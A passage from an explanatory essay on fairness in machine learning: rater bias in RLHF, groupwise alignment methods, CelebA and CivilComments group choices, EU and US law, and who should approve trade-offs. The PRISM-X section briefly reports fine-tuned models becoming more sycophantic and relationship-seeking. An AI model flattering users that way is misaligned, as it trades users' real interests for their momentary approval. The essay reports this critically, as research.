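These results concern only average satisfaction. A model with a distortion of 1 could still give a small group nothing but answers it dislikes.

### Which raters do current methods favour?

Training on pooled comparisons favours whoever supplies the most of them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, RLHF has the same effect on people's welfare as picking a random rater for each prompt and following that person's choice. So if a group provides 5 per cent of the comparisons on a topic and everyone else disagrees with it, the group in effect gets its way 5 per cent of the time.

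Outsiders can seldom find out a group's share of the raters. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference datasets rarely include detailed information about raters. PRISM is an exception, for which 1,500 people in 75 countries rated answers from 21 models. Even PRISM has too many white, Western and English-speaking participants to represent the world's population.

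The resulting bias does not seem to favour the same people in every model. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models with human raters on content moderation. It calculated what share of each of the ten largest demographic groups was among the quarter of raters closest to the model. Some groups were closer than others across models and tasks, but in one dataset the closest groups changed from model to model. A developer therefore has to test each model instead of assuming that a known pattern applies.

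### Different answers for different groups

A chatbot with user accounts often has some information about the person it is answering. Suppose half of its users get a utility of 1 from answer X and 0 from answer Y, and the other half get the reverse. Any model that treats all users alike has an average utility of 0.5, while a model that is given each user's type can reach 1. The conflict disappears once the model can distinguish the groups, as in Liang and colleagues' lending example.

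It is harder to do this when groups overlap, because someone who is both young and a parent can get only one answer at a time. Training a separate model for every combination of groups would split the data too thinly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, instead keep one mix of answers and one weight for each group. For each user in training, their algorithm

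1. averages the mixes of all the groups the user belongs to, according to the groups' weights;
2. shows the user two answers, one of them drawn from this average, and records the choice;
3. updates the mixes and weights of those groups.

The final model averages the policies from all the rounds. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, within every group, no fixed mix of answers would beat the model's answers by more than a small margin. If there are m possible answers, K groups and T comparisons, and group k has a share p_k of the users, the margin shrinks roughly in proportion to

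√(m × log K / (T × p_k))

With enough comparisons, each group's distortion, measured against the best fixed mix for that group alone, is then at most Gölz and colleagues' limit. A group's distortion approaches 1 if its members share a favourite answer that the model is allowed to give. As in multi-group learning, listing more groups requires little extra data, but small groups need more data. Brodkey and colleagues point out that Ramesh and colleagues' objective, which controls only the highest group loss, gives the other groups no such guarantee.

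They tested their method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The six groups were the whole population and overlapping groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In a second test, a language model rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue while playing 16 different people. The table shows the distortion for the worst-off group.

| Method | Coffees | Sky answers |
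|---|---|---|
| Mix depends on the user's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm, one mix for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF, one mix for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal shares of every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

With NLHF, the worst-off group got about 78 per cent of the satisfaction it would have got from its own best mix, compared with about 93 per cent when the mix depended on group membership. Handing out coffees at random was better for the worst-off group than either method that learned one mix for everyone. Those methods raised average satisfaction overall but lowered it for several groups.

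The result is good evidence that ignoring group membership can be harmful, but choosing between four coffees is much simpler than training a language model to write. The researchers also used their judgement to choose the coffee groups after looking at part of the data, so groups chosen without looking at it might benefit less.

### How far can personalisation go?

The next step is to treat each person as a group of one. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries back after two years to talk to four models without knowing which was which. One was a standard Llama model. Another received a description of the participant in its instructions. The researchers fine-tuned the other two on PRISM ratings, one on everyone's pooled ratings and the other with an extra component that learned each person's tastes.

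Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but the personalised one was only slightly better than the pooled one. People's preferences about chatbot answers may have a lot in common, so that much of the benefit comes from asking a diverse group. Or about 45 ratings per person, given two years earlier, may have been too few to learn what made each participant different. The pooled model could also adapt to people indirectly, since people with different tastes tend to ask different questions. The study therefore doesn't show that conflicts between users are rare.

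Personalisation can also give people what they like at the expense of what is good for them. Fine-tuning made the models more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. Participants rewarded these traits in short conversations, but Kirk and colleagues worry about their long-term effects. A group could have a low preference loss and still be harmed in this way, because matching raters' choices lowers the loss even when they choose flattery.

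Serving groups differently also requires knowing who belongs to each group. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) judge each answer against the usual reward for users with similar preferences, so that people who are hard to please do not lose influence in training. This raised accuracy on a film-recommendation task from 63.8 to 65.8 per cent, but it requires a user identifier or a cluster for each person. People in Kirk and colleagues' survey viewed systems that ask for their preferences more favourably than systems that infer them from demographics or past chats.

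Telling a model who someone is can also lead it to treat people unequally. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored identical answers with a widely available type of reward model while changing only the race or gender mentioned in the prompt. Scores were systematically higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. That difference alone need not affect training that compares answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also gave higher scores to answers tailored to the person's race or gender, so training with it would encourage a language model to treat people differently even where race and gender should not matter.

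Personalisation can't settle decisions that affect several people at once. Wojtowicz and colleagues also studied preferences about who should receive a donated kidney. If two patients disagree about the rule for allocating a kidney, it can't be allocated by both of their rules. Personalisation also can't settle whether a chatbot should help with a request that could harm someone else, because that person has a stake in the answer too.

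When everyone has to get the same answer, a designer can at least avoid answers that some people strongly dislike. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the model write several candidate answers and chooses the one that scores highest on a version of Rigobon's exponential formula that uses ratings instead of losses. The score is the worst-case average rating over shifts in the mix of raters, with a penalty on the size of the shift. It requires no group labels. A higher λ gives more weight to the lowest ratings. Suppose eight of ten raters give answer A a 9 and the other two give it a 1, while all ten give answer B a 7. A has the higher average, 7.4. With λ at 0.05, A still scores higher, at 7.1 to B's 7. With λ at 0.5, A's score falls to 4.1 and B is chosen.

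In Zou and colleagues' tests, this approach reduced disagreement among raters while keeping average quality competitive. However, developers rarely have several ratings for each new answer, so in practice the method estimates disagreement from how much a reward model's scores vary under small perturbations. Even with real ratings, the formula treats a careless rating of 1 the same as a 1 from someone the answer would seriously harm.

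## Who should choose the set, and how?

Measurements can't show whose wishes should prevail when people disagree about a chatbot's answers, or how many extra errors one group should bear to spare another, so somebody has to decide. At present that is usually whoever labelled the data, built the benchmark or tuned the model, and few of these people set out to decide whose errors matter. It would be better to leave the measurements to experts, give affected people a say in which groups and harms to consider, and have someone accountable to all of them approve the trade-off in public.

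### How blond men became a group

Several sets of people made the choices that turned the blond men in CelebA into a group. Researchers in Hong Kong assembled 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, with 40 labels for each photograph, such as "male", "gray hair" and "pointy nose". *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014), which introduced the collection, presents it as a database of more than eight million labels. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) points out that the 2014 paper's only account of where the labels came from is a sentence crediting "a professional labeling company".

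*Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017) gives more detail, obtained from the Hong Kong group. The labellers were 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30 from mainland China, and the work took three months. The paper's estimate that each made about 50 decisions a minute looks far too high. If they shared the photographs equally, labelled each one once and worked eight hours a day for 60 days, each would have made five or six decisions a minute. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) adds that the documentation contains little about how the labellers settled unclear cases or how consistently they applied the categories.

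Other researchers then used these labels. Sagawa and colleagues crossed "male" with hair colour to get their four groups. *Fairness GAN* (2018) used "male" as the protected attribute and "attractive" as the outcome, so the same labellers' opinions determined both the groups and the right answers. To compare skin tones as well, its researchers had to label one photograph of each celebrity by hand. Studying a group that the dataset's builders left out may therefore require ten thousand new judgements, whereas the groups they recorded need none.

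### Which identities count in CivilComments?

CivilComments shows how benchmark researchers add choices of their own. Staff at Jigsaw, a Google company, listed more than twenty identities that crowd workers should look for in online comments. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues acknowledge in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) that the list is not comprehensive. They wanted to cover many identities, but also needed ones that raters could recognise accurately and that appeared often enough to give meaningful results.

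Koh and colleagues cut the list to eight identities for the WILDS benchmark. They merged five categories of sexual orientation and gender into "LGBTQ", and combined Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and atheist with "other religions". They dropped mental illness because they had too little data to estimate accuracy for it. The eight include Black and White but not Asian or Latino, perhaps for the same reason.

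These choices make statistical sense, since each of the eight identities has at least 500 toxic and 500 harmless comments in the test data. But within the merged group, a model could get better on comments about atheists and worse on comments about Jewish people without any change in the worst-group score. That could hide a problem, since Borkan and colleagues found that comments mentioning Jewish people were among those whose toxicity models were most likely to overestimate.

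After talking to the dataset's creators, Koh and colleagues also replaced an earlier competition's several metrics with worst-group accuracy, for simplicity. Borkan and colleagues had recommended a set of metrics because a single number can hide important information. For example, worst-group accuracy gives equal weight to flagging a harmless comment and missing a toxic one. The groups also depend on whom a comment mentions, not who wrote it, so the score does not show whether a model wrongly flags Black authors more often than others.

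The choice of training groups also affected which identities the errors fell on. The group DRO model that reached 70.0 per cent worst-group accuracy trained on four groups, defined by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned Black people. Koh and colleagues picked that identity because an earlier model had been least accurate on harmless comments that mentioned it. Models trained on the four groups did slightly better on comments mentioning Black people, but worse on some other comments, such as harmless ones mentioning LGBTQ people. Sampling toxic and harmless comments equally, without naming any identity, had already reached 69.2 per cent, so naming one hardly changed worst-group accuracy.

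Developers make further choices when they tune a model, which may include how to handle people whose recorded race is "Other". *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) compares three options: treating them as a separate group, moving each person into the racial group of the most similar person in the data, and ignoring them in training. Developers make many other choices out of habit. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, report that developers sometimes reuse whatever metrics their organisation already has, and that one widely accepted standard allows a gap of up to 10 per cent between groups.

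Most of these decisions were reasonable for building a benchmark or comparing methods, but a company might copy the groups into a product without asking whether they suit the people who will use it.

### What European law allows

Many of the methods in earlier sections need data that European law restricts. The General Data Protection Regulation bans organisations from processing data on race, religion, health, sexual orientation and some other sensitive matters unless an exception applies. (Sex and age are not on this list, so companies can record them more easily.)

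The EU's AI Act of 2024 provides an exception for work on bias. Article 10 covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring and lending. Their developers must examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. If it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, they may process sensitive data, under these conditions among others:

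- Other data, including synthetic and anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The developer limits access to the data and does not pass them to anyone else.
- The developer records why the data were necessary.
- The developer deletes them after correcting the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first.

Because the exception covers correction as well as detection, it arguably allows a developer to use sensitive labels in group DRO. But the deletion rule could leave a developer who has fixed one version of a model with no labels for testing the next. Article 10 also doesn't list the groups to compare or set a limit on the gap between them, so the developer still has to choose both.

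The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postpones the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. The European Commission had also proposed letting developers and users of other AI systems process sensitive data to correct bias. The company's speech recogniser is probably not a high-risk system, so the company should check the amended wording before it records its customers' ethnicity.

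### What American law allows

In the United States, the main legal question is what a company may do with group data it already has. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans two kinds of discrimination at work. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a practice that harms one group more than others without enough justification, even if nobody intended the harm.

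*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes how disparate-impact cases have traditionally worked. The worker shows that a specific policy caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer can reply that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, but the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. If the policy is to use a hiring model, a robustly trained model could be that alternative.

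In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidelines behind this approach are unconstitutional. The EEOC is the federal agency that enforces Title VII. The office argued that liability should extend only to practices that show "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination", and that the guidelines "pressure employers to engage in race-based decision-making". The office would also require any alternative to serve the employer's purpose equally well.

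That last condition could rule out much of what worst-group training offers. A model that is more accurate for one group and no less accurate for the others would still count as an alternative, but one that improves accuracy for the worst-served group and lowers average accuracy by two points, as group DRO did on CelebA, might not.

Other federal agencies have moved in the same direction. The Education Department will now treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission followed in August (Appel, *FTC pares back disparate impact*, 2026). The EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the EEOC's own guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

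The EEOC has also reduced its support for measures that take groups into account. Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance* reports that the agency withdrew several documents on voluntary affirmative action plans. The agency then voted to propose that employers no longer report their workforce demographics, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. Without those reports, outsiders would find it harder to tell whom an employer's hiring model affects.

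These changes weaken federal enforcement but do not repeal the law. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, courts do not have to follow the Office of Legal Counsel, and workers can still bring their own cases.

### Labels in training and labels in decisions

Group DRO needs group labels only during training. If the finished model does not receive race as an input, two job applicants who differ only in race get the same score. With a separate threshold for each group, one could be hired and the other rejected because of race. Since 1991, Title VII has explicitly prohibited employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

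It is less clear whether an employer may use racial labels to train a model. The model applies the same rule to everyone, but the employer chose that rule with race in mind. The closest guidance may be *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case about a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. The city threw out the results because white candidates had done much better than others, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful. But the Court added that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

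Training a model seems more like designing a test than discarding its results. A court might reject the comparison, though, especially if the employer kept retraining until it got the racial results it wanted. The Office of Legal Counsel's objection to race-based decision-making could also apply to training.

Companies can lower this risk by training on groups defined by the cause of the errors, such as chest drains or bad telephone lines, and using racial labels only to check the results. Experiments by Alloula and colleagues suggest that this often works better anyway.

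### Who has the best claim to decide?

The argument for letting developers choose is that they have the competence to measure the effects of each choice. Only the speech company can establish that moving from Model 1 to Model 2 halves the errors for B speakers and doubles them for A speakers. But measuring this tradeoff does not show whether it is justified. Developers also have a stake in the choice. For example, a company may earn most of its money from the largest group. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, observes that developers typically optimise models for accuracy and efficiency, not fairness.

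Regulators have a mandate that developers lack, because their powers come from a legislature that voters can replace. They can also set rules for every company in a market, so no company loses business to competitors by spending more to serve a minority well. And they can look at several systems together. In the earlier example of a hospital and a bank, each institution protected its own worst-off group but both groups ended up worse off overall, which neither institution could have seen from its own data.

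However, governments themselves make some of the worst mistakes. Baumann describes a Dutch system for detecting childcare benefit fraud that disproportionately targeted low-income families and minorities and led to wrongful accusations. Austria's public employment service used an algorithm that gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support. Regulatory protection can disappear after an election, as the 2026 changes in the United States show.

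Affected people live with the errors and know things about them that error rates don't measure, such as how much more a wrong word matters in a call to an ambulance service than in a request for a song. But affected people are on both sides of the trade-off. If 90 A speakers and 10 B speakers each voted for the recogniser that suited them, Model 1 would win by 90 to 10. Luo and colleagues also cite evidence that people tend to judge a system fairer when it has decided in their favour.

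A panel of citizens drawn by lottery would reduce this conflict of interest, since most members would gain nothing personally. Everyone would also have an equal chance of taking part, which is attractive for publicly funded systems. But the panel may include nobody from a small group. With 20 members, the chance of this is 12 per cent for a group that makes up a tenth of the population and 82 per cent for one that makes up a hundredth. If the panel decides by majority vote, it will also tend to favour large groups, for much the same reason as average-loss training does.

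The four arguments support different powers. Developers should have authority over the measurements because they have the competence to make them. The people affected have a right to propose groups, describe harms and object, but not to decide alone, because people on the other side of the trade-off are affected too. The trade-off needs approval from someone responsible to both sides. For a hospital or a lender, that suggests a public body or regulator, advised by a citizens' panel if the stakes justify the cost. For a film recommender, the company can reasonably decide, as long as users can find out what it decided and can easily leave.

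### Choosing whom to ask

Before consulting anyone, the organizer has to decide whom to invite, which again raises the question of whose errors count. If the speech company invites only speakers of accents A and B, it has already decided that these are the groups that matter. Speakers of accent C, who would do much worse under Model 2, won't be there to object.

Choosing a panel by lottery still requires decisions about whom to include. Organisers who want a balanced panel have to choose which characteristics to balance, such as age, sex or region. Even in a simple lottery, someone has to choose the population to draw from. If the company draws from its current users, it leaves out people who gave up on the recogniser because it failed to recognise their speech.

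There is no complete solution, but the company can make its first list easier to correct. It can draw participants from everyone it means to serve, seek out people who have complained or left, and let anyone propose a missing group. It can also take a random sample of the recogniser's mistakes and look for what the speakers have in common, which requires no list. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* recommends evaluating models on the finest groups possible, and collecting more demographic labels if experts in the field think the existing ones miss important groups. Privacy limits how far a company can follow that advice.

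### What people chose when researchers asked them

Earlier researchers have asked for people's views on fairness in three main ways. Some asked participants to correct individual decisions, some asked them to choose between models, and some explained a few fairness metrics and asked which they preferred. Luo and colleagues object that all three tie people's answers to metrics that experts had already defined.

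In their study first released in September 2025, they gave participants more freedom. They recruited 30 people in Glasgow with no AI expertise, from 10 nationalities and 11 types of profession. Each spent nearly two hours with a model that classified loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. Participants chose which features mattered for fairness and ranked them, picked or invented a metric for each, and set the most unfairness they would accept.

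The participants went well beyond the characteristics the law protects, adapted their metrics to the context, and set limits that varied but were stricter than the usual ones. In an earlier study on predicting child maltreatment, people preferred the same metric for every protected characteristic, but they had only three metrics to choose from. The participants in the later study had eight and could also create their own.

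In February 2026, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues went further in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asking 18 people to write their own fairness criteria for a similar credit model. In sessions of about 95 minutes each, participants first described fairness in their own words, then turned their ideas into precise rules with help from a software tool and a researcher. Each participant produced between one and five criteria, for a total of 47.

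| Type of criterion | Criteria | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| One existing metric of outcomes | 15 | 8 |
| Several existing metrics combined | 8 | 6 |
| A new metric of outcomes | 6 | 5 |
| A rule about which features the model uses, and how | 18 | 12 |

Of the 15 criteria that used a single existing metric, 13 concerned features with no legal protection. One participant made unskilled workers the protected group and required the model to be as likely to recognise a creditworthy unskilled worker as any other creditworthy applicant. Another participant protected applicants over 65 as well as those under 25, although researchers who use this dataset normally protect only the young.

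The participants also disagreed with one another. One thought the lender should not collect data on gender at all. Another would give the model each applicant's gender but not let it affect the decision. A third wanted men and women to have equal chances of a good rating, and each person's rating to stay the same if only their gender changed. These wishes conflict in practice, because a lender that never records gender cannot check whether men and women have equal chances, or use gender to define groups in group DRO.

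The consultation method also affects which opinions are recorded. In the earlier study, Luo and colleagues analysed responses from only 26 of their 30 participants, because the other four cared about which features the model should use and the study was about outcomes. When the later study allowed rules about features, two-thirds of the participants wrote at least one. A consultation that only lets people choose groups for an uncertainty set could miss that many of them object to something else, such as the features a model uses.

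Neither study shows what the public as a whole wants, because both were small and most participants were young and recruited through a university or social media. In the later study, the researchers explained eight standard metrics before participants wrote their criteria, which may have influenced what they wrote. More importantly for robust training, participants judged a single model. They could demand very little unfairness without seeing whom that would harm or deciding how many more errors one group should bear so that another had fewer.

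These studies therefore support consulting people about groups and harms more strongly than letting them set the trade-off. A list based on discrimination law would not have included unskilled workers, and a lender could now test whether its model underrates them.

### What experts can settle

Słowik and Bottou offer five recommendations for using DRO against bias, which they regard as a minimum:

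1. Identify the groups at risk. Consider who will use the system, who has faced discrimination in similar settings, and whether there are enough data to measure each group reliably.
2. Find each group's lowest achievable loss.
3. Decide whether those losses are acceptable, and fix the cause first if they are not.
4. Use DRO, with those losses as calibration constants, to build one model that does not do much worse for any group.
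5. Release the system on a trial basis and examine the cases where it does worst. If they reveal a group that the designer missed, add it and start again.

This order is good because it stops a designer from using DRO to hide bad data. But Słowik and Bottou leave open what is acceptable in step 3, how much worse is too much in step 4, and who should bear the errors of the trial in step 5. They also do not specify who should decide these questions. The table separates what experts can measure from what needs someone's approval.

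| Task | Experts can measure | Someone with authority has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the groups | Where errors are high, and why | Which groups to protect, including those with few data |
| Finding each group's best result | The lowest loss with present data, and the likely gain from better data | Whether to pay for better data |
| Setting the size of the set | How much the population has shifted in the past | How unlikely a shift must be before the designer can ignore it |
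| Choosing a model | Each group's errors under each option | How many extra errors some people should bear to spare others |
| Running a trial | Error rates, and patterns in the worst cases | Who takes part, and when to stop |

The person who approves the trade-off does not need to understand group weights or calibration constants. Developers can train a range of models, discard any that allow a Pareto improvement, and report how many people in each group would get a wrong result from each remaining model. In the earlier hospital example, the board would see that choosing Model S over Model R means 15 fewer wrong results in group 3 and 41 more in the other groups. It would also need to know how serious those errors were and what patients in each group thought of the trade-off.

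A trial needs particular care when errors can hurt people. A hospital could first run the model alongside its doctors without acting on the results. That would reveal many of the model's mistakes before they harmed any patient, although someone would still have to establish the correct diagnoses.

### What to publish

A published record lets people challenge a choice that they had no part in making. It has to cover the groups, the scale and the tuning as well as the method. The speech company's record could contain the following:

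- The groups were accents A and B, as speakers described themselves. The company considered accent C but had too few recordings to test it.
- The uncertainty set allowed any mix of the two accents, and the company compared them on raw loss.
- The company chose Model 2 over Model 1. For every 10,000 words that its users say, this means 300 fewer errors for B speakers and 900 more for A speakers.
- The company chose the final settings on a separate set of recordings, and the record gives the results for the other settings it tried.
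- The record describes whom the company consulted, how it found them, what they disagreed about, and what it changed as a result.
- A named person approved the choice and gave reasons, and users can ask that person to review it.

Publishing results for a very small group can reveal facts about individuals, so a company may have to combine some groups in the public version and give the full figures to a regulator or auditor. In the United States, a company that records how it weighed the interests of different racial groups may also create evidence for a disparate-treatment claim, which gives it a reason to keep the record vague or avoid measuring at all. Regulators who want honest records would have to say which uses of group data they consider lawful.

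The record should also state what would prompt a review of the decision. The speech company could commit to a review once it has enough recordings to test accent C. It could also commit to one if B speakers exceed 25 per cent of its users, because Model 2 would then make fewer errors in total as well as fewer for the worst-served group.
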